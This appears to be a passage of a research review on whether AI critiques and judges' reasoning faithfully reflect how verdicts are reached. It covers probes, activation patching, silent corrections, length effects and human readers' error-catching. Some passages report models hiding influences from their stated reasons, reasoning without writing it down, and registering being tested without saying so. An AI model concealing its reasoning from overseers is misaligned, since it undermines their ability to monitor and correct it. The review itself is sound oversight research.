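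Such edits could reveal an influence that a critique leaves out, without anyone planting a cue. Suppose a judge prefers answer A "for its clarity" but prefers B after the edit removes the length direction. Length then probably influenced the verdict, and the critique didn't mention it. This inference could be wrong, because longer answers are often more complete, and the same direction may carry some information about completeness. Mukherjee and Sitaram measured verdicts but didn't compare them with written reasons.

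Explanations based on a model's internal activity can also mislead. A common shortcut, direct logit attribution, ranks a model's components by how much each contributes directly to the output. This ranking had a correlation of only 0.31 with the ranking researchers got by disabling components and checking how the verdict changed. The shortcut misses effects that pass through other components, which made up 82% of the biased effect.

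### Present, influential or used

Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish three claims that are easy to run together. Applied to step 2 of the proof, they are:

- Decodability: a probe can tell from the critic's activations whether step 2 is false.
- Causal influence: changing those activations changes the verdict.
- Causal use: when the critic reached its own verdict, it relied on the information that step 2 was false.

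The experiments show that information about the better answer can be decoded from the judges' activations, and that the activations influence the verdict. They don't show whether the judges used that information to reach the verdict.

Finding information in a judge's activations doesn't show that the judge used it to reach a verdict. On LLMBar, a probe could recover the better answer from most judges' activations while their verdicts favoured the worse one, so that information evidently didn't decide the outcome. Researchers can also change activations enough to flip a verdict, but this doesn't show that the judge normally decides that way. The two kinds of evidence may not even concern the same process. The depth at which patching changed a judge's verdict was unrelated to how much a probe improved on that judge, with a correlation of 0.06.

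The evidence that the judges' internal activity affects their verdicts is stronger for the biases than for quality. Disabling certain heads reduced the position bias, so those heads had been contributing to the verdicts. The researchers report no similar result for the information about which answer was better.

A critic has performed a check only if its verdict depends on the item being checked. Even if a probe can clearly detect the false step in P₂ from the critic's activations, the critic hasn't performed the check if it accepts the proof anyway.

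*Cherry-pick Override* found a similar gap without looking at activations. It revisited cases where a judge had ruled for one side although the evidence conflicted, giving the judge the same claim and evidence in a fresh conversation. The judge was asked whether there was material evidence on both sides and had to quote some for each. GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the conflict in 29 of its 44 cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. On one-sided claims they had judged correctly, they reported a conflict only 7.5% and 11.6% of the time, respectively. Two other judges failed a preset test of whether the question worked for them. Terra and Sonnet could therefore usually recognise the conflict when asked. But the question draws attention to the conflict, and the paper notes that the judges may not have registered it while reaching their verdicts.

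### Corrections that never reach the text

Information can also affect an answer without appearing anywhere in the reasoning. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write the opening of a solution, including an arithmetic mistake such as 3 + 4 = 6. They placed this opening at the start of a model's reasoning trace, let the model continue, and compared the conclusion of the trace with the answer that followed.

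In one case, the mistake carried through the whole trace, which ended with a result of $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18. On school-level word problems, three small models from the DeepSeek-R1 family gave the right answer after an uncorrected trace in 55% to 78% of cases, and openly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B openly corrected the mistake in 42.7% of cases and gave the right answer after an uncorrected trace in another 20.1%.

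The models might have remembered the answers from training, or ignored the trace and solved the problem again. Phan and colleagues tested for memory with newly written problems, and the silent corrections persisted. The corrections also persisted when the researchers hid the question, leaving only the faulty trace, or made the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above". These controls make it unlikely that the models ignored the trace, but they don't rule out some recalculation, because a trace usually repeats the numbers in the problem and a model can redo a sum while writing its answer.

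Silent correction is much rarer without planted mistakes. At most 1.9% of unaltered traces reached a wrong conclusion but then gave the right answer, partly because few traces reached a wrong conclusion at all. The 8-billion-parameter R1 model did so in 17.5% of its traces on the word problems, and it still answered correctly in about one in nine of those. The planted mistakes were also unusually easy to catch. A model would seldom write 3 + 4 = 6 itself, and the mistakes it does make are more likely to be ones it can't detect.

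The researchers subtracted the models' average activations in ordinary runs from those in silently corrected ones. Adding this vector to a model's activations made the model better at identifying mistakes, and subtracting the vector made the model worse. When the researchers translated the vector into the nearest words, the list for Qwen3-4B included "wrongly" and "Nope", and the list for a larger R1 model began with "Wait".

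All of these models were solving problems, so the experiment doesn't show how often a critic detects an error in someone else's work without mentioning it. But if critics also do this, a critique can omit checks that affected the verdict, as well as report checks that didn't. A critic might reject P₂ because its activations reflected the error in step 2, then write only about the proof's layout. A short critique is therefore weak evidence that the critic checked little.

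### The probability of the verdict word

The software that runs a language model can often report the probability of each token, which seems to be an easy way to see how close a verdict was. For example, a verdict of "incorrect" was presumably close if that token had a probability of 55% and "correct" had 45%.

*Cherry-pick Override* measured the probability GPT-OSS-120B assigned to its verdict after writing its reasons. Across 279 responses, the median probability was 1.000 and the lowest was 0.99998. In the 57 cases where the model wrongly ruled for one side, the correct label, "conflicting", was never among the 20 most likely tokens.

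The model may still have been uncertain earlier. By the time it reached the verdict, it had already written a paragraph arguing for one side, and the verdict only had to match that paragraph. Someone who has just written "step 5 does not follow, so the proof fails" will give the verdict "incorrect", however hard it was to decide about step 5. The probability of the verdict word therefore measures how well the verdict fits the critique.

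An earlier attempt in the same study asked the model for a single-letter verdict without reasons first. It failed because the main alternatives to the chosen letter were punctuation marks and word fragments rather than other verdicts. Even when researchers can compare the verdicts, the margin between them may be a poor guide to whether the judge is right. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that, on the misleading LLMBar pairs, this margin was worse than chance at identifying which of a judge's verdicts were right.

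Running the critic many times from the beginning gives a better estimate of how certain the verdict was than the probability at the end of a single critique. If the critic writes 100 critiques of the same proof and rejects it in 60, the verdict was far from certain, even if every critique ended with a probability of 1.000. The definition of a performed check uses probabilities estimated from repeated runs like these. Forcing the critic to answer partway through a critique can also show when the uncertainty disappears.

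### Translating activations into words

A probe detects only what researchers trained it to detect. Newer tools are designed to describe activations in ordinary language. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team considers monitoring activations directly increasingly urgent, because models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise found the reasoning traces of GPT-6 Astra less informative to monitors than those of GPT-5.6 Sol. If critics follow the same trend, the text a reader sees will cover less of the reasoning behind the verdict.

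*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool, built from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

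A description can earn the reward despite containing a false detail, as long as the detail does little harm to the rebuilding. On the researchers' tests, the descriptions did become more informative during training. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they also revealed cases where the model had registered that it was being tested but its output didn't mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed the audit's findings by independent methods.

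Simpler tools that list the concepts present at a given layer also produce errors. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) improved one such tool, mainly by discarding groups of activations that gave poor readings and by filtering out spurious words afterwards. They present the work as preliminary.

A description of a critic's activations is another language model's account of how the critic reached its verdict. If it indicates that the critic skipped step 2 of a proof, researchers still have to test that by making step 2 false and seeing whether the critic rejects the proof.

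## What extra length does to accuracy and to faithfulness

A longer critique could be better because it is more accurate (its verdict is right more often) or more faithful (its stated reasons are closer to the ones that produced the verdict). People often treat evidence of accuracy as evidence of faithfulness, but a critic can have either without the other.

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* measured both properties on the same reasoning traces. The method splits a trace into steps and identifies which earlier steps each one needs. In the n³ − n proof, step 4 needs steps 1 and 3 but not step 2. The method then estimates how much the model's prediction of each step depends on the earlier text:

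unfaithfulness = dependence that the needed steps don't account for / total dependence on earlier steps.

If the model's prediction of step 4 also depended heavily on step 2, the model would be using a step that the proof doesn't give as a reason for step 4. On mathematics and multi-step questions, the share of such dependence was only weakly or inconsistently related to whether the answer was right. The models were solving problems rather than reviewing work, but the result is a good reason to look at accuracy and faithfulness separately.

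### Judges that reason before the verdict

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared small judges with their reasoning traces switched on and off. The judges were three Qwen3 models, and they picked the better of two answers from RewardBench, a set of comparisons with known preferences. With the trace on, the largest judge, which has 4 billion parameters, gained 10.5 points on average and used 1.82 times the computation. The researchers also tried helping the judges without a trace, by giving them either a reference answer written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a rubric. These are the results for the largest judge:

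| Category | No trace | No trace, reference answer | No trace, rubric | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 95.1% | 93.2% | 96.1% |
| Hard chat | 60.1% | 70.3% | 68.9% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 90.0% | 95.3% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning | 77.1% | 85.7% | 78.5% | 96.1% |

On the reasoning questions, a reference answer alone gave the judge about 45% of the gain it got from the trace. On safety, both kinds of help beat the trace. So the trace helped partly by supplying information that someone could have given the judge directly. The smallest judge, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50%, worse than guessing, on hard chat and safety even with its trace on.

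Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, made similar comparisons on three benchmarks. The gains were largest in mathematics and coding, while safety and knowledge questions showed little improvement and sometimes got worse. They then read individual cases and found three patterns. Reasoning helped when the judge had to verify something, such as an intermediate step. It was redundant when the better answer was obvious from surface cues. It did harm when the judge widened its evaluation to include irrelevant considerations, a pattern they illustrate with examples but don't count. A critic that checks a proof and then discusses its layout could go wrong in the same way.

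Another experiment seems to contradict them on mathematics. In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had small judges mark students' solutions as correct or incorrect, with a limit of either 10 or 8,192 tokens. Of the 13 judges that could work under both limits, eight were more accurate on mathematics with the 10-token limit. Qwen2.5-3B scored 96.0% on GSM-Plus, a set of arithmetic word problems, with 10 tokens and 85.5% with 8,192. On general questions, eight of the 13 were more accurate with the larger limit. Qwen3-4B rose from 71.4% to 94.6% on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word in a sentence refers to.

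Most of the disagreement about mathematics comes from how the studies were set up. Laddha and colleagues gave their judges the correct answer, often with a worked solution, and counted a verdict as right if it matched whether the student's final answer was correct, so a judge only had to compare two answers. They told it to focus on the final answer in the 10-token prompt and to reason step by step in the longer one. A judge that rejected a solution because of a real mistake in the working would have been marked wrong if the final answer happened to be correct. The judges in *Reasoning Is Not Free* had to work out for themselves which answer was better. A critic reviewing a new proof also has no correct answer to compare against, so the gains in that study are a better guide to how much reasoning would help it.

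Laddha and colleagues' own figures cast doubt on their conclusion that the task, rather than the judge's ability, determines whether reasoning helps. On WinoGrande, Qwen3-4B gained 23 points from the larger token limit, while LLaMA-3.1-8B lost 16. Qwen3-8B had little to gain because it already scored 93.8% with 10 tokens. On mathematics, the five judges that benefited from the larger limit all had 3 billion parameters or fewer. This resembles the earlier finding that written reasoning matters most for models that can't do the task without it.

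Longer reasoning can also give a bad instruction more influence. When Laddha and colleagues told Phi-4-mini to be strict, its accuracy fell by 1.4 points with a 10-token limit and by 11.9 points with an 8,192-token limit. But Qwen3-4B's accuracy varied less across such instructions with the larger limit, so this isn't a general rule.

When judges give a score out of five, whether longer reasoning makes them more accurate depends on whose scores are treated as correct. Phi-4 and Phi-4-Reasoning share a base model, but only Phi-4-Reasoning always reasons at length. On 80 conversations, its scores had a correlation of 0.57 with those of much larger models, compared with 0.21 for Phi-4. On summaries scored by people, Phi-4 had a slightly higher correlation with the human scores, at 0.52 compared with 0.48 for Phi-4-Reasoning.

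In most of these experiments, the extra text was a reasoning trace or other working that came before the verdict, so they don't show that publishing a longer critique afterwards would make the verdict more accurate.

### Content against token count

If reasoning helps, the reason could be what the extra text contains or that each extra token gives the network another pass over the problem. Comparing long traces with short ones can't settle this, since models tend to write more on harder questions. In *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) had two small models answer each mathematics question ten times. On the MATH problems, one model's wrong answers averaged 6,106 tokens and its right answers 2,460. Question difficulty could explain that gap, so the averages alone don't show that long reasoning causes wrong answers.

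Most of that gap comes from comparing different questions. Su and colleagues therefore ranked the ten answers to each question by length. In three of the four combinations of model and test set, accuracy peaked at the second or fourth shortest answer and then declined. In the other, the shortest answers were the most accurate. The decline may be partly artificial, because the researchers capped answers at about 8,000 tokens, and a model that hit the cap may not have reached a final answer. Even among answers to the same question, some may be longer because the model had already made a mistake.

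Researchers can set the length of a model's reasoning themselves, so that the model's difficulty with a problem can't explain the added length. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), the software added the word "Wait" whenever a model tried to stop early, and it cut the reasoning off at a fixed token limit. Beyond about 7,000 tokens, extra reasoning changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, and this happened sooner on easier problems. But a model that reads "Wait" every time it tries to finish may take it as a sign that its answer is wrong.

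Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, came closer to isolating the effect of length. They sampled each of 25 models many times on the same questions. They paired a shorter trace with one at least 1.5 times as long, keeping only pairs where another model judged that both followed the same plan. For Qwen3-4B, the raw correlation between length and accuracy was −0.252, but with the plan held fixed it was about zero.

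Across 13 independently trained reasoning models, the longer trace in a pair was 0.5 percentage points less accurate on MATH problems, which is almost no difference. Five small models derived from DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.9 points from the longer trace. Models without reasoning training gained little on MATH but more on easier word problems, where Mistral 7B improved by 7.9 points. The comparison holds the plan fixed, which excludes cases where a model uses the extra length to try another approach, so these figures don't show whether a second approach helps.

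Wang and Reid then had a model label what the longer traces added, without telling it which trace had reached the right answer. Elaboration and restatement were no more common when the longer trace beat the shorter one than when it lost. For the models derived from DeepSeek-R1, checking a result and substituting it back into the problem were both more common in the wins. Checking was also more common in the wins for the other reasoning models. These associations don't show that checking caused the wins, since a model already on the right track may also write checks more easily.

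In a second experiment, they had models rewrite traces in a concise and a verbose form with the same facts and operations. They hid the numbers so that a model couldn't copy the answer, then asked it to finish the problem. The verbose form typically raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points, based on the more cautious of two methods for checking that the content matched. The main result is that verbosity helped in 25 of 32 combinations of model and test set, but this counts a combination if either method gave a positive effect. If each effect were equally likely to be positive or negative, between 16 and 21 combinations would count by chance. On a coin-flipping puzzle, the verbose form lowered one model's accuracy by about 21 points.

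A related experiment with six models tested the effect of padding the concise form with fluent text that contained no reasoning. The padding changed accuracy little, from 2.5 points below the concise form to 4.9 points above it. A fuller explanation of similar length beat the padding on every model, by 2 to 25 points, which suggests that more words per step sometimes helped.

The consistency of AI judges may also depend more on what they write than on how much. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found that deeper reasoning made judges' preferences only slightly more consistent. Having judges write their own rubric first reduced contradictions between their preferences by 16.1% when they saw the same two answers in both orders. Both changes add text, but a rubric gives the judge a fixed standard to apply to each answer.

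These results suggest that a critic of the n³ − n proof could improve its verdict by re-deriving step 2, but probably not by restating it at greater length. The critics that wrongly accepted a step after repeating its calculation had only restated it. Nobody has yet repeated the same-plan comparison with critics, whose job is to check someone else's work from the beginning.

### Long traces come from hard questions

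In their study of hints in exam questions, Chen and colleagues found that traces that hid a hint's influence were usually longer than those that acknowledged it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports both this result and a contrary suggestion, that penalising models for length may make their responses unfaithful. Hard questions can also produce Chen and colleagues' result, which is often used to argue that long reasoning is a bad sign. Such questions lengthen the trace and can also change how often a model acknowledges a hint.

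Suppose a hint changes the model's answer in 200 cases, and researchers count the traces that admit it:

| Questions | Short traces that admit the hint | Long traces that admit the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 48 of 80 (60%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Hard | 4 of 20 (20%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All | 52 of 100 (52%) | 38 of 100 (38%) |

In this invented example, long traces are 10 points more likely than short ones to mention the hint, both on easy questions and on hard ones. Over all the questions, they are 14 points less likely to mention it, because most of the long traces come from hard questions, where traces mention the hint less often. So we can't tell from the overall averages whether a longer trace on the same question would have been more or less faithful. The example doesn't show that Chen and colleagues' result is wrong.

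Difficulty can also make long traces look more faithful. Hard questions tend to get higher scores on tests that cut a trace short, and they also have the longest traces. So within the same set of traces, the longer ones could look less faithful on a hint test but more faithful on a cutting test.

The remedy is to sample a model many times on the same question, with the same cue, and compare its long and short responses. For a critic, the critiques compared should also give the same verdict, since a rejection has objections to explain and an acceptance may not. This would not remove the problem entirely, because a critic may write more on the runs where it is unsure.

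*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) plots length against faithfulness separately for each set of questions. Faithfulness here means that the confidence a model expresses in its reasoning trace matches an estimate of its actual confidence. For two models, faithfulness did not simply rise or fall with length. The method used to estimate the model's confidence made a more obvious difference.

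### Training models to write less

Another way to study length is to change it through training. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained three models to reason in fewer tokens. They used different training methods and length targets, which gave 15 settings to compare with the original models. One task was to predict from a patient's records whether the patient had diabetes.

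To measure faithfulness, they asked whether a trace helps someone predict what the model will do next. A second model sees the answer for one patient and predicts the answer for a similar patient, first without the trace and then with it. If a is the share of correct predictions, then

faithfulness = (a with trace − a without trace) / (1 − a without trace).

If the trace raises correct predictions from 70% to 79%, it provides 9 of a possible 30 points, so the score is 30%.

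The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. One method shortened Olmo3-7B's traces by about 70% and cut its score from 38.4% to 21%, but another shortened Qwen3-8B's traces by 65% and raised its score from 29.8% to 33.1%. The change in score had a correlation of 0.46 with the change in length, which could easily be chance with only 15 settings. The change in score had a correlation of 0.87 with the change in consistency, which is how often the model gives the same answer when asked again.

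The diabetes task shows how this happens. The original Olmo3-7B answered yes for every patient whose glucose was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others, and its traces described glucose as the deciding factor. After training, in one setting, it answered yes for 91% of patients in the diabetic range, about half of those with borderline glucose and a quarter of those with normal glucose. Its traces still described borderline glucose as the main risk factor. The score on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%, mainly because the model no longer reliably followed the rule it described. A critique can likewise become less faithful with no change in its wording if the critic starts to apply its stated standard inconsistently.

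The traces helped least when the second patient's details changed the model's answer. The definition of a performed check depends on these cases. In them, reading the original model's trace made predictions 2 to 3 points worse than having no trace. A reader who trusts a critic's stated reasons may therefore expect its verdict to stay the same when it would change.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also added cues, such as a user's political leanings, and tested whether a monitor could detect from the trace that the cue had changed the answer. The training mostly preserved this ability, which declined mainly when the traces became very much shorter. Admitting an influence may take only one sentence, so a short critique can include it.

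*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) varied the number of reasoning traces per problem, not the length of each trace. Four models solved 100 arithmetic problems with 1, 5 or 20 separate traces per problem, and the most common answer became the final one. A trace counted as faithful if its answer differed from the one the model gave without reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.27 with one trace, 0.89 with five and 0.66 with twenty, while GPT-5.2 scored 0.54, 0.51 and 0.50.

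The jump in the score from 0.27 to 0.89 more likely comes from a fault in the measurement, perhaps in how the software extracted the answers, than from Claude second-guessing itself when it has to produce several traces, as Mehta suggests. The model writes each trace separately, without information about how many others there will be, so the average score should stay about the same however many there are. The measure also marks a trace as unfaithful whenever the model could have got the same answer without it, which is common on easy arithmetic.

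### Long explanations mention more

A longer text mentions more things, so it is more likely to mention whatever a researcher is looking for. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, studied this problem with 75 models. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question, checked whether the model's answer changed, and searched its explanation for the inserted word. In one case, a model had to decide whether a description of a man sweeping the ground implied that he was outdoors. Calling a nearby building "greyish" raised the probability of "yes" from 0.2% to 93.8%, but the explanation did not mention the word.

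The simplest score, the Counterfactual Test, is the share of influential words that the explanation mentions. A model can score 100% by copying out the whole question. The Correlational Counterfactual Test prevents this by measuring the correlation between whether the explanation mentions a word and how far that word shifted the model's probabilities. A simpler version, the phi-CCT, uses only whether the answer changed, not how far the probabilities shifted.

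The difference between these scores is easy to see with an invented critic. It reviews 1,000 stories, each with one irrelevant detail added, and the detail changes the verdict in 20 of them. Its critiques could mention the details at these rates:

| Style of critique | Influential details mentioned | Other details mentioned | Counterfactual Test | phi-CCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 50% | 0.27 |
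| Long | 18 of 20 | 490 of 980 | 90% | 0.11 |
| Copies out the story | 20 of 20 | 980 of 980 | 100% | no correlation |

The long critiques do much better on the Counterfactual Test, but a reader learns less from each mention of the detail. The detail had changed the verdict in 10 of the 59 cases where a short critique mentioned it (17%), compared with 18 of 508 for long critiques (under 4%). Studies that count how often a critique mentions a cue have the same weakness unless they also count mentions of cues that had no effect.

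The correlation scores are also biased, in favour of short explanations. When influential details are rare, a few unnecessary mentions lower the scores more than a few omissions do. If half of the details in the example had changed the verdict, with the same rates of mention, the phi-CCT would be 0.50 for the short critiques and 0.44 for the long ones. In one of Siegel and colleagues' datasets, only 1.4% of the inserted words changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer. The model's concise explanations scored higher than its comprehensive ones on both correlation tests, but that doesn't establish that they were more faithful.

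Siegel and colleagues therefore propose a single score, F-AUROC, that covers several explanation lengths. They ask a model for explanations ranging from "very concise" to "very comprehensive", and plot the share of influential words mentioned against the share of other words mentioned. The score is the area under the outline that joins these points. It is 0.5 if mentions have nothing to do with influence and 1 if they match it perfectly. The short and long critiques in the example would together give 0.80. Within each model family, larger models scored higher, so they were better at mentioning the influential words.

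F-AUROC scores a model rather than individual explanations, so a reader can't use it to choose between a long critique and a short one. The main effect of asking for more detail is that the critique misses fewer influences but mentions more irrelevant ones. Which error is worse depends on the reader. Someone auditing a critic for bias may want every possible influence listed, while an author deciding what to revise needs to know which ones mattered.

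### The kinds of length that nobody has tested

The studies lengthened text in different ways, and most changed several of the four kinds of length at once: the number of objections, the steps per objection, the words per step, and the amount of padding.

| Study | Whose text | What varied | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayarao and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues | Judges | Reasoning on or off, all kinds mixed | Accuracy |
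| Laddha and colleagues | Judges | Token limit and prompt, all kinds mixed | Accuracy |
| Wang and Reid, same plan | Problem solvers | Mainly steps and words, including checks | Accuracy |
| Wang and Reid, rewrites | Problem solvers | Words per step, and padding | Accuracy |
| Lewis-Lim and colleagues | Models making predictions | Training to write less, all kinds mixed | Faithfulness |
| Siegel and colleagues | Models explaining answers | Concise or comprehensive, all kinds mixed | Faithfulness |
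| Mehta | Problem solvers | Number of traces, none of the four | Faithfulness |

The best evidence on how different kinds of length affect critics still comes from the CriticGPT experiment, which varied the number of objections, and Mahmud's, which varied the amount of step-by-step tracing. They measured whether the objections were true and whether the verdicts were right. Even the accuracy results for words per step and padding come only from models solving problems rather than critiquing solutions.

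None of these studies varied one kind of length in a critique and measured whether the critique became more faithful.

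## How human readers respond to longer critiques

One good trial has measured how padding a critique affects its readers, though nobody has measured how it affects the critique's faithfulness. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) describe the trial in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*. They ran it at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine-learning conference where researchers review one another's papers. They picked one review of each of ten papers and wrote a longer version by hand, trying to add nothing useful. They copied the paper's abstract, repeated the reviewer's summary under strengths and weaknesses, opened each text box by restating its heading, and spelled out the reviewer's multiple-choice answers. The average length rose from 268 words to 755. Then 458 researchers who hadn't reviewed these papers each received one paper with either the short or the long review, chosen at random, and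 rated the review on a seven-point scale.

The original reviews received an average rating of 3.73 and the padded ones 4.29. Goldberg and colleagues also report an effect size of 0.64, which is the chance that a random rating of the padded version of a review is higher than a random rating of the original, with ties counting as half. If padding had no effect, it would be 0.5. For example, if the padded version were rated higher in 52 of 100 such pairs, the same in 24 and lower in 24, the effect size would be (52 + 12) / 100 = 0.64. Padding would have a clear advantage overall, but it wouldn't have helped in 48 of the pairs.

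The evaluators also rated four qualities on five-point scales. Padding raised the rating for coverage, meaning that the review "covers all the required aspects", by 0.83 points. Some evaluators may have given credit for fuller text boxes. But padding also added 0.31 points to the rating for how well the review supported its claims, even though repeating a claim doesn't support it. Padding had a smaller overall effect on meta-reviewers, who oversee other reviewers, than on ordinary reviewers (0.39 points compared with 0.58), but there were too few meta-reviewers to tell whether they are less susceptible.

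This is strong evidence of length bias in people, but only indirect evidence about AI critiques, because humans wrote the reviews and the evaluators rated each review's quality, not whether its verdict was right. Readers who know that an AI can easily produce 500 extra words may discount length, but an AI's padding may also be harder to spot than a copied abstract. The evaluators were volunteers with nothing at stake, which may have made them careless, but they were experts with the paper in front of them. Most people who read AI critiques are probably no better able to recognize padding.

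A favourable verdict also distorts these ratings. Goldberg and colleagues compared how authors rated pairs of reviews of their own paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. The two reviews were of similar length, and other people had rated them about equally. The authors still rated the favourable review 1.4 points higher on average, more than twice the effect of padding. Developers have a similar reason to like an AI critique that approves their code. Trębacz and colleagues report 80% positive reactions to OpenAI's code reviewer, and *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that developers in a field experiment at a Swedish company mostly preferred reviews led by AI. Both results show that people like these critiques, which is weak evidence that the critiques are right.

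### Length and confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured confidence instead of rated quality. People read a model's answer to a question, with an explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The 179 people in the experiment on length each judged 40 answers. The explanations came in nine styles, which combined three lengths with three levels of stated confidence: "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" and "I am sure". The shortest style gave the answer and the stated confidence but no reasons. The median lengths were:

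| Model and questions | Long | Short | No reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 115 words | 34 words | 9 words |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 64 words | 24 words | 9 words |
| GPT-4o-mini, trivia | 95 words | 24 words | 9 words |

People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and least confident when there were no reasons. The researchers used AUC ("area under the curve") to measure whether people had also become better at telling right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the probability that a reader is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. Suppose a reader's confidence is 90% and 60% in two right answers, and 70% and 50% in two wrong ones. The reader is more confident in the right answer in three of the four possible right-wrong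 pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with answers that gave no reasons. The data were about four times as likely if length had no effect on this ability as if it had one.

The design probably lowered both figures, however. The researchers set how confident each explanation sounded, so "I am not sure" often came with an answer that the model had good grounds for. In a separate experiment with ordinary explanations, the AUC was about 0.6, still far below the 0.75 to 0.78 that the researchers got from the probabilities the models assigned to their own answers. Readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the researchers kept only the cases where the stated confidence matched these probabilities. An accurate statement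 of uncertainty may therefore help readers more than a longer explanation.

These models are old, and they answered only 50% to 63% of the selected questions correctly. The long explanations also contained more reasons, so the study didn't test the effect of padding alone. The texts explained answers rather than criticising someone's work. Still, most of the readers knew too little about the subjects to check the answers, much like a person reading an AI critique of unfamiliar work.

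Neither rated quality nor confidence is what an overseer needs, meaning someone who relies on critiques to decide which work to accept. An overseer needs to catch errors: to reject the verdicts that are wrong without also rejecting the ones that are right. A simple measure of this is

discrimination = Pr(reader accepts | verdict right) − Pr(reader accepts | verdict wrong).

If a longer critique raises both probabilities by 15 percentage points, it has only persuaded the reader. We subtract one probability from the other because a reader who rejects everything also catches every error. The definition of a performed check includes a subtraction for the same reason.

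### Errors that readers miss

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, measured how well readers caught errors. They gave 24 people, mostly professionals, 15 critical-thinking questions, each with a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion from GPT-5, and asked them whether the response was correct. Eight responses were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had planted an error in the conclusion and left the analysis unchanged. The table gives the estimated share of correct judgments, with 95% intervals.

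| GPT-5's response | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| Correct | 72% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 80% (54–93%) |

When the AI was wrong, people did best with medium-length responses, but this is weak evidence for an ideal length. The intervals overlap, and the researchers didn't vary the length of any one response. They sorted the 15 responses into three groups by word count afterwards. Each group averaged only two or three wrong responses, so one unusually easy question could produce much of the pattern. The longest response was only 150 words, which is short for a critique.

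The way people missed the errors is more worrying. The analysis was sound but didn't fit the conclusion, so a reader could catch the error by comparing the two. Some did, including one who wrote that "there is a switch at the end", but people tended to go along with the conclusion. A critic's verdict can also contradict its reasons, as the Qwen team saw when it rewarded a critic for its reasons alone. These results suggest that many readers would follow the verdict anyway.

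In a larger experiment, reported in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three science articles, such as a study's location or main finding. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, and another saw the three paragraphs most relevant to the answer. The third group was told that "a different AI will check the answer" and saw a language model's explanation. The researchers had told this model to justify the answer, though it sometimes argued against a wrong one. The third group was therefore reading something close to a critic that approves nearly everything and gives fluent reasons.

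| Measure | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Judgments that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |

The last row follows from the two above it. If 70% of answers are right and w is the share of wrong answers that people accept, then

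w = 0.5 + (share accepted − share judged rightly) / 0.6.

For readers shown the AI explanations, this gives 0.5 + (0.865 − 0.808) / 0.6, or about 0.60, so they caught only about 40% of the errors. These figures are approximate because 30% was an average, but Irons and colleagues also found that this group caught significantly fewer errors than the others.

Overall accuracy fell by only five points, which wasn't statistically significant, and confidence didn't change. Most answers were right, and the group with AI explanations accepted about 98% of those, which hid most of the damage. Someone monitoring this group's overall accuracy or confidence could easily have concluded that the explanations were harmless and saved time.

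The harm occurred mostly in answers that listed or summarised several points, although the researchers looked at this only after seeing the main results. On short factual answers, the three groups were about equally accurate. Irons and colleagues didn't vary the length of the explanations, so the experiment can't show whether longer ones would have been worse. But readers who saw paragraphs from the article caught about twice as many errors as those who saw the AI's reasons. That suggests lengthening a critique will help readers more if it adds quotations from the work than if it adds argument for the verdict.

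### What more objections can do

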